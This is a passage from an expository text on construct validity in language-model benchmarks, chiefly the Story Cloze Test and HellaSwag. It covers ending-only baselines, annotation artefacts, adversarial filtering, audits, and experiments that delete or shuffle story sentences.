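Psychologists have long had the same difficulty with traits such as personality, which they can't measure directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. It has several parts. Content validity is whether the items cover all the important aspects of the ability. Convergent validity is whether scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity is whether they diverge from scores on tests of different abilities. For language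 models, researchers now use "criterion validity" to mean whether scores correlate with performance on tasks outside the test that require the ability.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and narrowed them down by keyword, an automatic screen and manual checks. A team of 29 experts then examined the remaining 445 benchmarks. Among their findings:

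- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and 32.4% with a human score.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are somewhat rough. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a difference of a few percentage points wouldn't change the overall conclusion, and Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper.

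The Story Cloze Test is too old to be in the sample, but its 2016 paper can be judged by the same criteria. The paper defines a story carefully and reports a human score, although the filter guaranteed that score. It doesn't define "deeper story understanding", which a good score is meant to show, and it compares methods without a statistical test.

Bean and colleagues also note that common-sense tests make it hard to separate reasoning from knowledge the model already has. They suggest testing the knowledge directly first. For Stacey's story, this would mean asking whether anyone can drive a destroyed car. If a model answered correctly but still chose the ending in which she drives the car to work, it would have failed to apply the fact to the story, rather than lacked the fact.

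HellaSwag, a newer benchmark in which a model picks the best of four continuations, shows how clues in the answers can undermine validity. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the opening text or replaced it with meaningless filler, and about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Without the opening, Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, made the same choice on 69% of questions, with 43% right both times and 26% wrong both times. The 43% is more worrying, because random guessing would get only 25% right on a single attempt.

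Other evidence concerns whether success on one test predicts success on other tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says, for example, that models' scores should converge across benchmarks that all measure mathematical reasoning. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, made a similar comparison for common sense. They ran 23 models from older open families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on four common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and checked whether the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request.

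The common-sense scores were most useful for predicting accuracy on two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether events are physically possible. For models from a family that the prediction method hadn't seen, predictions that included these scores explained 48% and 45% of the variation in accuracy on the two tasks. The scores didn't help predict accuracy on sarcasm. After Gevers and Daelemans allowed for model size, model family and scores on tests of other abilities, none of the individual correlations remained statistically significant, though with only 23 models the analysis could easily have missed a real but moderate relationship. Overall, benchmarks also correlated less strongly with tasks in their own area than with tasks in other areas, although social and physical reasoning were partial exceptions.

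The study didn't include the Story Cloze Test, so its evidence about that test is indirect. Every task in the study was multiple choice, so the results can't show whether a model that chooses well also writes or explains well. Zhu and colleagues also say that the Story Cloze Test doesn't cover the core aspects of narrative structure. In their account, understanding a narrative involves point of view and the relationships between characters as well as events and their causes, and five short sentences leave little room to develop any of these.

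Gevers and Daelemans also tested revised versions of the four benchmarks, which other researchers had filtered or reworded to remove known flaws. Most ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and none was consistently better at predicting performance on other tasks. The clearest difference was in WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The original had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but the reworded version had a correlation of only 0.35. A revision like version 1.5 of the Story Cloze Test can therefore remove clues from the endings without establishing whether a model with a higher score understands stories better.

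## Picking the ending without reading the story

The first premise, that nobody can tell the right ending from the wrong one without the context, is the easiest to test. A researcher gives a program only the two endings and counts how often it chooses correctly. If the premise holds, this program, called an ending-only baseline, will score about 50%. In 2017, three teams built one for the Story Cloze Test, and all three baselines scored above 70%.

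### The style classifier

Schwartz and colleagues wanted to know whether a writing task affects a writer's style. The Story Cloze Test suited this question because people had written three kinds of ending for the same stories: the original fifth sentence, a right ending and a wrong one. They gave a classifier only the endings, training it on 3,366 from the validation set and testing it on the 3,742 in the test set.

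The classifier describes each ending by a long list of numbers, called features, which come from:

- the number of words in the ending
- sequences of one to five words, with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its grammatical category
- sequences of four characters, including spaces and punctuation

The replacement removes most of the subject matter. "Karen hated her roommate" and "Tom washed her car" both become a name, a past-tense verb, "her" and a noun. The character sequences keep a little more of the content, such as the "hate" in "hated".

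A method called logistic regression then combines the features:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the value of one feature, scaled between 0 and 1. Each w is a weight that the program learns from the training endings, and b is a constant. A feature with a positive weight raises the estimated probability that the ending is right. The formula has no term for plot, motive or facts about the world.

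When the classifier judged endings one at a time, it labelled 64.5% correctly. The character sequences alone did almost as well, at 63.9%. When the classifier chose between the two endings of an item, its accuracy rose to 72.4%.

Much of that rise occurs because the classifier only has to score the right ending above the wrong one, not place each on the correct side of a fixed cutoff. If its scores for right and wrong endings follow two bell curves of equal width, and the two scores in a pair are independent, an accuracy of 64.5% on single endings implies about 70% on pairs. The remaining two points may come from what the endings in a pair have in common, such as their author and topic, since the effects of these on the scores cancel out when the classifier compares the endings.

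Schwartz and colleagues then added scores from a language model trained on ROCStories, which compared how probable each ending was with and without the context. The combined system won the 2017 competition with 75.2% accuracy, but it answered only about 52 more of the 1,871 questions correctly than the version that ignored the story. The context was still of some use. The language model scored 67.7% by itself, and it can't have learned how workers write wrong endings, because it wasn't trained on any. Either method could probably have answered many of the questions.

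Zheng Cai, Lifu Tu and Kevin Gimpel published an ending-only model at about the same time. Schwartz and colleagues reported that it scored 72.5%, practically the same as the style classifier. In *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, a third team, Mihaylov and Frank (2017), represented each ending by the average of its word vectors. With one set of vectors, their program scored 70.7% from the endings alone and 72.4% with the context added. With another set, it scored 71.7% and 72.1%, a difference of about seven questions.

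Mihaylov and Frank also trained a neural network on ROCStories, using endings borrowed from other stories as the wrong ones. It did little better than guessing on the actual test. Roemmele and colleagues had more success with manufactured wrong endings, so the method can work. Still, the weaker result suggests that programs trained on the validation set learned something from it that they would not have learned from ROCStories.

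### How right and wrong endings differ

Schwartz and colleagues, and later Sharma and colleagues, looked for the differences these programs used. The mood scores below come from VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

| | Right endings | Wrong endings |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 8.75 words | 8.47 words |
| Average mood | 0.146 | 0.011 |
| References to characters | More pronouns | More names, especially as the first word |
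| Last word | More often a past-tense verb | More often a common noun |
| Other signs | "and", adjectives, "to" with a verb, exclamation marks | "not", "hates", verbs ending in "-ing", "pizza" |

Each clue is weak. A length difference of a quarter of a word is tiny, and the weight for opening with a name is just 0.21, which multiplies the odds that an ending is wrong by e^0.21, or about 1.23. But several weak clues often occur together. The wrong ending to the story about the broken coffee grinder, "Sammy was not that much into coffee", opens with a name (weight 0.21), follows it with a past-tense verb (0.11) and closes with a common noun (0.17). Starting from even odds, these three features raise the probability that the ending is wrong to about 62%, and a program can calculate this without reading the story.

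### Why the writing task leaves clues

Such regularities are called annotation artefacts. They come from the way people wrote the test items, and they make it possible to pick the right answer without the skill being tested. In the Story Cloze Test, they probably arose because workers were told to write a good ending and then a bad one. The bad ending is harder to write, since it has to follow the same rules as the good one but not fit the story. Workers earned 10 cents a pair, so they had an incentive to find a quick way of writing it.

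One quick way to write a wrong ending is to deny something the story implies. Sharma and colleagues print an item about Ramona, who is unhappy in her job, fails to get a raise and sets up an interview somewhere else. The right ending is "She was offered the new job at a higher salary." The wrong one, "Ramona had no reason to want to change jobs anymore," contradicts the context, as the designers wanted. But people usually need a negative word to deny something, and a program can count negative words without interpreting the sentence.

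Another way is to keep the sentence but change an object in it. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as the reason for "pizza", an object people easily think of in a hurry. The names may have a similar explanation. "She" comes naturally to someone continuing Ramona's story, while a writer breaking away from it may feel the need to name her. The 2017 and 2018 papers don't report any test of this explanation for the names.

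Schwartz and colleagues suggest a more psychological explanation, which they say needs more investigation. Earlier studies had found that people who are lying also use fewer pronouns and more negative words, and writing an ending you know is wrong might put you in a similar state of mind. Most of the artefacts can be explained without this, since writers taking shortcuts would produce them anyway.

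The organisers' random split of the items may have made matters worse. Fewer than 300 people wrote all the endings, so the same workers' habits must appear in both the validation and test sets. Training on some workers' endings and testing on others' would show how much of the 72.4% depends on individual habits, but Schwartz and colleagues kept the official split.

Careful instructions to writers may make it harder to pick the right answer without reading the story. The people who wrote the alternatives for COPA, the earlier test about causes and effects, had to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. Schwartz and colleagues ran their classifier on COPA, and it scored 53.2%, close to chance. They acknowledge that COPA's smaller size could be part of the reason.

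### The organisers' reply

Mostafazadeh and colleagues accepted that right and wrong endings differ in ways unrelated to reasoning about the story, but left open whether the cause was an artefact or the way stories generally end. The second possibility is reasonable. If everyday stories tend to end happily, for example, a program that prefers cheerful last sentences has learned something true about stories.

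To find out what the classifier has learned, researchers could test it on endings that nobody wrote to be wrong. They could collect fifth sentences written for other purposes, ask readers to rate how well each one ends a story, and run the classifier without retraining it. If it still preferred the better endings, it would have learned about stories, whereas a drop to 50% would mean it had learned how Mechanical Turk workers write when asked for a bad ending. Schwartz and colleagues recommend building tests from rated natural sentences for much the same reason, although they don't propose this experiment.

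They trained the same kind of classifier to tell the original endings from the right endings in the test. Both are good endings to the same kind of story, so a classifier that had only learned to recognize good endings should have struggled to separate them. The classifier was correct 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for telling right endings from wrong ones. Evidently the writing task strongly affects how people write an ending, even when the ending's quality doesn't change.

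The classifier distinguished original endings from wrong ones with 75.6% accuracy, so on this measure the right endings lie somewhere between the two. For instance, opening with a name is a sign of a wrong ending when the alternative is a right one, and of a right ending when the alternative is an original one. Wrong endings seem to be less like the natural ends of stories, but the difference could also come from how involved the writers were. People may write most fluently when they finish their own story, less so when they finish someone else's, and least when they have to give it a wrong ending.

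The evidence favours artefacts as the main explanation, though how stories really end may contribute a little. Mostafazadeh and James Allen, who had both worked on the original test, then joined Sharma in trying to remove the clues, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Version 1.5

Sharma and colleagues began with their own ending-only classifier, which was similar to the one by Schwartz and colleagues but also used VADER's sentiment score and a measure of each sentence's grammatical complexity. It scored 71.5% on the original test. With word sequences alone it scored 69.7%, and with only length, sentiment and grammatical complexity it scored 50.3%, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that word sequences were the main problem.

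The 50.3% is lower than the difference in mood between right and wrong endings would suggest. The probability of a difference that consistent arising by chance was about 3 in 10⁵⁴. Given the number of endings, that implies a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which should be enough to pick the right ending about 60% of the time. Sharma and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, and mood may well have been a more useful clue than they thought.

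They then collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and compared two ways of getting wrong endings.

In the first way, a worker still read four sentences and wrote both endings, as in the original procedure. But the endings now had to stay on the story's subject, differ in length by no more than two words, and have a similar tone where possible.

In the second way, a new worker took a complete story and changed the fifth sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The changed sentence still had to make sense by itself, its length could change by no more than three words, and the worker couldn't just insert "not". This gave workers less freedom, because the wrong ending had to keep most of the structure of a sentence written as a real ending.

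Neither method helped much at first. When workers were asked to match length, subject and tone, the ending-only classifier scored 70.9%, less than one percentage point below its score on the original test. When they edited a real ending, it scored 69.5%, a drop of only two points.

Sharma and colleagues judged the second method slightly better. After three readers had checked each story, they released version 1.5 of the Story Cloze Test, with 1,571 items in the validation set and 1,571 in the test set. These are the scores they report on the two test sets:

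| Method | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, which uses events, mood and topic | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Ending-only classifier | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Word vectors, ending closest to the context | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Mood, compared with the whole context | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| Mood, compared with the last sentence | 52.2% | 52.5% |

The leading system lost almost 17 points on version 1.5, where it was barely better than comparing average word vectors and worse than a program that never received the story. Its designers had built it to follow the sequence of events, but each sequence included the ending, so it could use the same clues as the other programs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had relied on the biases of version 1.0 instead of understanding the context. But a system can also lose points when new items differ from its training items in ways unrelated to those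 biases, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

The right and wrong endings are more alike in version 1.5 than in the original. Sharma and colleagues counted how often each word sequence appeared in right endings and in wrong ones. The standard deviation of the differences fell from 13.9 to 7.0, and the results for characters and grammatical categories were similar. Version 1.5 is 16% smaller, which would lower these figures a little, but not by half.

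An accuracy of 64.4% is still a problem. Random guessing on 1,571 items has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so the classifier's accuracy is more than eleven standard deviations above chance. A program would get the same score if it could use clues in the endings to answer 29% of the items correctly and guessed on the rest. For version 1.0, the equivalent figure is 43%, so the repair removed about a third of the advantage a program can gain without reading the story.

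The 64.4% comes from one simple classifier, and a more powerful model might score higher. The paper doesn't specify which endings the classifier was trained on before it was run on the new test. If they were the old ones, part of the drop only means that the old patterns no longer applied, and a classifier trained on the new endings might have found new patterns. Training on the old endings would also help to explain why the score fell from 69.5% to 64.4% between the first comparison and the finished test, since the readers' check in between removed stories that people found unclear, not items whose answers could be guessed from the endings alone.

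Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the score is high for a program that ignores the context, and that the data must still contain hidden patterns. They recommend reporting results on both versions and keeping future tests blind, so that competitors can't tune their systems to the biases.

A stricter solution would be to use every ending twice, once with a context that makes it right and once with a context that makes it wrong. "Karen hated her roommate" is wrong after a wonderful concert, but it would be right after a night when the roommate abandoned her in a strange city. Any program given only the endings would then score exactly 50%. Researchers have done something similar with questions about images, by pairing pictures for which the same question has different answers. For stories, it would mean writing new contexts to suit the endings, which is harder than editing a sentence.

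### Adversarial filtering

Schwartz and Yejin Choi, who had worked together on the style classifier, helped to develop a different fix, called adversarial filtering, in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). The team had a language model write many wrong endings, instead of asking people to write them more carefully, and used classifiers to remove the obvious ones.

SWAG is a set of about 113,000 questions based on video captions. Each question gives one caption and the first few words of the next, and a program chooses how the sentence continues. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. The right continuation is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the three wrong ones is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right answer is usually the video's real next caption. For the wrong answers, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates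 per question, and filtering reduced these to nine by repeating the following steps:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training a classifier and 20% for testing it.
2. Train the classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each question in the test part, compare the classifier's score for the real ending, f(real), with its score for each wrong ending currently in use, f(wrong). If f(real) > f(wrong), the wrong ending is easy.
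4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused candidates that have higher scores than the endings they replace.
5. Start again with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Because each round uses a new split, the finished questions should be hard for this kind of classifier whichever part of them it learns from. The procedure replaces wrong endings rather than deleting the questions a classifier gets right.

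The classifier in SWAG combined four small models that used stylistic features, such as length, word choice, the order of common words and the probability a language model assigned to the text. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the remaining endings and removed those that were gibberish or as good as the real one.

This was an improvement, but it didn't remove every clue. The best ending-only model in the 2018 paper still scored about 43%, compared with 25% for guessing among four choices. The best model with the context scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, because their filters considered only style.

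Results from BERT, a language model that Google released later the same year, confirmed the warning. After fine-tuning, BERT reached 86.7% on SWAG. In the follow-up paper *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested it on altered versions of the questions. With the context removed, it still scored 74.8%. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on the unaltered questions. Shuffled words can't describe a sensible next event, so BERT must have been recognising the vocabulary of machine-written text.

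Filtering had failed because the language model that wrote the wrong endings was too weak. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on the same kind of endings with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. BERT could detect a flaw in every candidate, so swapping one for another didn't help. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, its accuracy dropped below 30%.

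### HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues therefore built HellaSwag, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It has 70,000 questions, some from video captions and most from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. People scored 95.6%. BERT scored 47.3% when trained on HellaSwag but only 34.6% when trained on SWAG, even though the two benchmarks are supposed to test the same ability. This is good evidence that BERT had learned patterns specific to SWAG.

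Building HellaSwag also showed that making questions harder for models can make them unfair. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions, but people scored only 60%. Some of the machine-written endings that BERT wrongly chose were good endings. The researchers had workers identify the realistic ones and replaced them over several rounds, until human accuracy reached 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, to 51.7% on the final video questions.

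Adversarial filtering can remove only the clues that its classifier detects. Zellers and colleagues estimated how a better model might do by filtering a set of WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT and testing the larger version on them, which scored 63%. They expected somebody to solve HellaSwag eventually, perhaps through patterns that BERT had missed, and proposed using the best models available to build a new version each time one was solved.

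But researchers kept using HellaSwag for years after much stronger models arrived, and Gevers and Daelemans still counted it among the widely used common-sense benchmarks in 2026.

### An audit of HellaSwag

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, another version of *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which researchers commonly use as the test. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to check each question for errors. It found that:

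- 39.7% had an ungrammatical opening, including nearly all of the video questions
- 84.5% had at least one nonsensical wrong answer
- 21.1% had another answer as good as the official one
- 4.1% had no plausible answer at all

A language model's judgments of grammar and sense can be wrong, but some of them match what happened during construction. The share of questions judged to have several good answers was 31.3% for the video captions and 16.3% for WikiHow, and it was in the captions that people had struggled to find the real ending.

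In their tests without the opening text, which kept only the few words that begin some of the answers, Chizhov and colleagues had the models choose in two ways, either by the average log-probability of each answer or by naming the number of the best one. Their published breakdown of right and wrong choices gives these accuracies:

| Model | How it chose | With the opening | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
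| Llama 3.2 1B | Log-probability | 62% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Log-probability | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Named a number | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Log-probability | 87% | 65% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Named a number | 86% | 50% |

All of these models beat the 25% expected from guessing, and Qwen answered 70% of the questions correctly from the endings alone. GPT's endings from 2019 are often implausible in any context, and a model that is good at predicting text will give them a low probability. This clue differs from the one in the Story Cloze Test. Nobody trained these models on labelled wrong endings for the experiment, so their scores don't depend on learning the habits of a particular group of writers. Length also affected the results, as Llama was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

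Most of the models' choices stayed the same when the opening was removed or replaced with the filler text "Lorem ipsum". Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, could explain why models still chose right answers, but it can't easily explain why they also repeated many of their wrong ones. Chizhov and colleagues reject contamination as the main cause.

They also say that the opening plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag can't accurately measure common-sense reasoning. The first claim is a little too strong. A model that had understood the opening would also make the same choice with or without it whenever the endings alone pointed to the right answer. In the table, the opening added 15 to 36 percentage points, so the models did use it. But we can't tell from a HellaSwag score which of the correct answers depended on the opening.

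To fix these problems, Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 questions. They removed questions with the errors they had found or with answers of very uneven length, and then any question that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the opening. On the remaining questions, the smaller models scored below 25% when they saw only the answers. This doesn't show that the clues are gone, because the researchers used the same models to choose the questions and to test the result. Removing the questions that a group of models can answer will lower that group's score even if other models could still find clues in the answers.

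## Whether models use the story as a sequence of events

A program that needs the context to choose an ending may still use very little of it. The second premise, that using the context requires following events and their causes, therefore needs separate tests. Researchers have checked it by deleting context sentences, shuffling them and, recently, disabling parts of a language model during the test.

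### One sentence instead of four

*A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Siddarth Srinivasan, Richa Arora and Mark Riedl, 2018) describes a program that did better with only the last sentence of the context than with all four. The program represents each sentence by a vector of 4,800 numbers, produced by a network already trained to predict neighbouring sentences in books. It adds the vector of the fourth sentence to the vector of an ending, and a smaller network estimates from the sum how likely the ending is to be right. In the version that uses the whole context, an extra network first processes the four sentence vectors in order and combines them into one.

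After training on the validation set, the program scored 72.6% on the test set when given only the endings, 76.5% when also given the fourth sentence, and 71.6% when given all four sentences. Adding the first three sentences seemed to reduce its accuracy.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggested two explanations but tested neither. By the fourth sentence, few continuations may still be plausible, and vectors learned from books may already favour the usual one, so more context would only add uncertainty. Alternatively, the workers who wrote the endings may have paid most attention to the fourth sentence. One item in the paper would fit either explanation, because its first three sentences add almost nothing to the fourth. Bob plans a long weekend of films with friends, and in the fourth sentence he spends it watching all his favourites with them. In the right ending he has a great time, and in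 the wrong one he stops talking to them.

Another possible explanation is that the extra network had too few stories to learn well. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 140 million parameters, and it was trained on fewer than 1,900 stories. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained the whole-context version only once, while the other scores are averages of five runs. When they trained on ROCStories instead, with random sentences from other stories as the wrong endings, the model scored 62.7% with the fourth sentence alone and 62.6% with the whole context. This model didn't benefit from the first three sentences, but a better one might.

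### Deleting and shuffling sentences

Cui and colleagues ran a fuller set of tests on a much stronger system, a fine-tuned BERT with an added component that compares the two endings directly. They deleted or rearranged context sentences in both the original test and version 1.5, the revision meant to reduce clues in the endings.

| Context given to the model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
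| Full story | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| Without the first sentence | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| Without the second sentence | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Without the third sentence | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| Without the fourth sentence | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| None (endings only) | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| Sentences in reverse order | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| Sentences in random order | 89.3% | 78.7% |

The endings-only scores are high. BERT's 80.6% is slightly above the 78% that a person could get without the story, a figure Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to Cai, Tu and Gimpel. On version 1.5, BERT scored 69.1% and Sharma and colleagues' simple classifier scored 64.4%, so the revised endings contain more clues than that classifier could detect.

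But the model does use the story when it has one. The full context adds 9.5 percentage points on version 1.0 (about 180 questions) and 12.9 on version 1.5 (about 200). The same team's earlier network, without BERT, gained only 1.9 points from the context on version 1.0, so BERT clearly made more use of the story, though these scores don't show how.

Most of this gain depends on the fourth sentence. Cui and colleagues call this a last-sentence bias, and that description fits some items, such as the story in which the word "tie" rules out a trophy for Janet. But someone who followed the events closely would also do worst without the fourth sentence. In Schank's scripts, each action creates the conditions for the next, so what can happen next usually depends most on the latest event. We would therefore expect removing the fourth sentence to cause a large drop both for a model that follows events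 and for one that only checks the ending against the sentence before it.

Deleting any one of the first three sentences barely changes the results, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because sentences in a short story convey overlapping information. If a story says that Janet's wrestling match ended in a tie, a reader can guess that she had trained for it. Deleting one sentence shows only that the model doesn't need it when it has the other three.

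When the fourth sentence is missing, the first three raise BERT's accuracy above the endings-only score by 3.0 points on version 1.0 and 5.8 on version 1.5, so the model does get some information from them. The table lacks the opposite case, in which BERT sees only the fourth sentence. If it still scored about 90% and 82% respectively, the earlier sentences would add nothing to its accuracy.

The averages can also hide items that depend on an early sentence. To reject the ending in which Gina looks for her phone in the living room, a reader has to remember from early in the story that it wasn't there. A few dozen of the 1,871 items could be like this without changing the average much, especially if deleting a sentence helps on some others.

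Cui and colleagues don't say in their paper whether they retrained the model for each kind of altered story. If they didn't, part of each drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing information. If they did, the model could have learned to rely on the information that remained.

Shuffling the sentences into a random order lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.8 points on version 1.0, or about 15 questions, and 3.3 points on version 1.5, or about 52. Cui and colleagues conclude that current models treat the sentences as "discrete clues" rather than as a sequence of events in time. They also suspect that knowledge of scripts would help a model little on this test.

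On version 1.5, reversing the story lowered the score by only 0.6 points, less than putting its sentences in random order did. If the model depended on chronology, reversal should have done more damage, because it puts every pair of sentences in the wrong order, while a random order does this to only half of them on average. One possible reason for the smaller drop is that a reversed story keeps neighbouring sentences together, which helps to show whom "he" or "she" refers to. The difference may also be partly chance, since fine-tuned models vary from one training run to the next.

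### People can restore the order

The "discrete clues" conclusion assumes that shuffling a story destroys information a reader needs. In a 2016 experiment, Mostafazadeh and colleagues asked people to put shuffled stories back in order, and the results suggest that shuffling destroys very little of that information.

The experiment used 50 randomly chosen stories and 50 by writers whose work had been consistently good. Five people put each story's shuffled sentences back in order, which gave 250 attempts per set. People restored the order perfectly in 95.2% of attempts on the stories by the consistently good writers and 82.4% on the random ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts. Even on the random stories, 96.0% of attempts had at most one sentence out of place.

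The selected stories rarely contained words such as "first" or "then", so people must have used other information. Mostafazadeh and colleagues point to storytelling convention and knowledge of how events follow from one another, for example that someone loses a phone and then searches for it.

When the order of a story can be worked out from its sentences, a person given the shuffled version could put it back in order mentally and then choose an ending. A model that did the same would lose hardly any accuracy, even though it was treating the story as a sequence of events. A small drop in accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't by itself show that a model fails to understand the story.

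The two experiments are only roughly comparable. People knew they had to restore the order, and they had all five sentences, including the ending. Cui and colleagues shuffled only the four context sentences and didn't instruct the model to reorder them. A closer comparison would have people choose endings for shuffled stories, which neither team tried.

Models can learn to restore the order too. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Brahman and Chaturvedi (2021), in *Is Everything in Order?*, fine-tuned a model called BART on about 78,000 ROCStories. It recovered the full order of 81.9% of the stories in a separate test set, almost exactly the human rate on random stories. BART's pretraining had included repairing texts with shuffled sentences, which gave it an advantage. T5, a similar model without this training, recovered 64.9%. These results show that a model of that period could work out the order of a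 story when trained to do so, but they can't show that BERT did this unprompted while choosing endings.

Restoring the order of a story's sentences takes more than recognising which ones are about similar things. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) includes a baseline that picks the order in which neighbouring sentences have the most similar vectors. It found the exact order of ROCStories 0.8% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The comparison is slightly unfair because the similarity of two sentences is the same whichever comes first, so the baseline can't distinguish a story from its reverse. But if that were its main problem, it would usually have found the right order or its exact reverse, and would have been correct about half the time.

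The order of sentences also doesn't always match the order of events. When experts marked the timing of events in 20 ROCStories, Mostafazadeh and colleagues found that the two orders matched only 55% of the time. Some of the mismatches must be overlapping events, since 10% of the marked pairs were simultaneous. Still, readers have to work out some of the timing themselves, even when the story is unshuffled.

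Shuffling would be more informative with stories that make sense in two orders. Suppose Maya and Leo fight and then go out to dinner. A good ending might be that they are glad to have made up. If they go out to dinner and then fight, a more natural ending would be that Leo goes home alone. A program that treated the sentences as separate clues would choose the same ending both times. People's success at restoring the order of shuffled ROCStories suggests that the dataset contains few stories like this, so it is poorly suited to testing knowledge of sequence.

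### Order in recent models

Recent experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect of scrambling a text depends heavily on the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied eight large language models on textual entailment, the exercise to which Mostafazadeh and colleagues had compared the Story Cloze Test. They removed all the nouns from each item, or shuffled its words, and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

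R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (normal score − chance)

The researchers compared two benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI. The sentences people wrote for MNLI contain clues to the answer, such as negative words in contradictions. ANLI has fewer such clues because its writers had to produce sentences that fooled a strong model. When the researchers removed the nouns, the systems that answered directly each kept 36–72% of their advantage on MNLI but 14–29% on ANLI. When they shuffled the words, the four models with public weights kept 32–52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any part of ANLI.

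Contamination could explain this, because a model might recognise even a damaged item. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items based on text published after 1 September 2026. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the new items in MNLI's style than on new items written to avoid the clues. The researchers conclude that this kind of robustness reflects the benchmark more than the model.

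The same formula gives a similar pattern for the Story Cloze Test. With the sentences in random order, BERT kept 98% of its advantage over guessing on version 1.0 and 90% on version 1.5. With no context, it kept 76% and 60%, respectively. Both changes removed a larger share of that advantage on version 1.5, which has fewer clues in its endings, so the small effect of shuffling on version 1.0 may be partly due to the test items.

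This may not hold for models that reason before answering. The study tested only one, Grok 4.7, which kept about as much of its performance without nouns on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), but it answered only 400 items per task.

Models can also perform equally well when the lines of a text are shuffled, even if later lines depend on earlier ones. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract an answer from written-out reasoning after its lines had been shuffled. Shuffling didn't change the accuracy of two large models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Extracting an answer is easier than working it out, so the models may not have had to reconstruct the argument.

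When a question is about causes or timing, however, order matters, and models can rely on it too much. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) used stories built from known causal chains, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting and then to a charity fundraiser. Some stories mentioned causes before effects, and others reversed the order. When models answered directly from the story, they tended to judge what had caused what by the order of mention, which misled them in the reversed stories. They could still work out the causes, since they did as well on reversed stories as on the others when they answered from a diagram of causes that they had extracted from the story.

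Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in newer models. They wrote 360 narratives, with a median of 17 events each, and asked five models how every event related in time to every other, with possible answers including "before", "during" and "overlaps". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right about 75.3% of the pairs it answered, compared with 59.4% for always saying "before". GPT-6-Luna scored 72.8%, compared with 62.0% for the same rule. Two other models did worse than the rule, and the fifth gave almost no usable answers.

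The models failed most on flashbacks, where the story mentions the later event first. Flashbacks may also tend to occur in stories that are difficult for other reasons, so the reversal may not be the whole cause. The task was also much harder than following a five-sentence story, partly because the models had to fill in very large tables correctly. But ROCStories usually present events in the order they happened, as when someone loses a phone and then looks for it, so a model that always assumes this order will rarely lose marks for it on the Story Cloze Test.

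### Switching off story features

All these experiments change the text and measure how the model's answers change. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They looked for internal features that track how story-like a text is, then measured how well the model did without them. Their main experiments used two models with public weights, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

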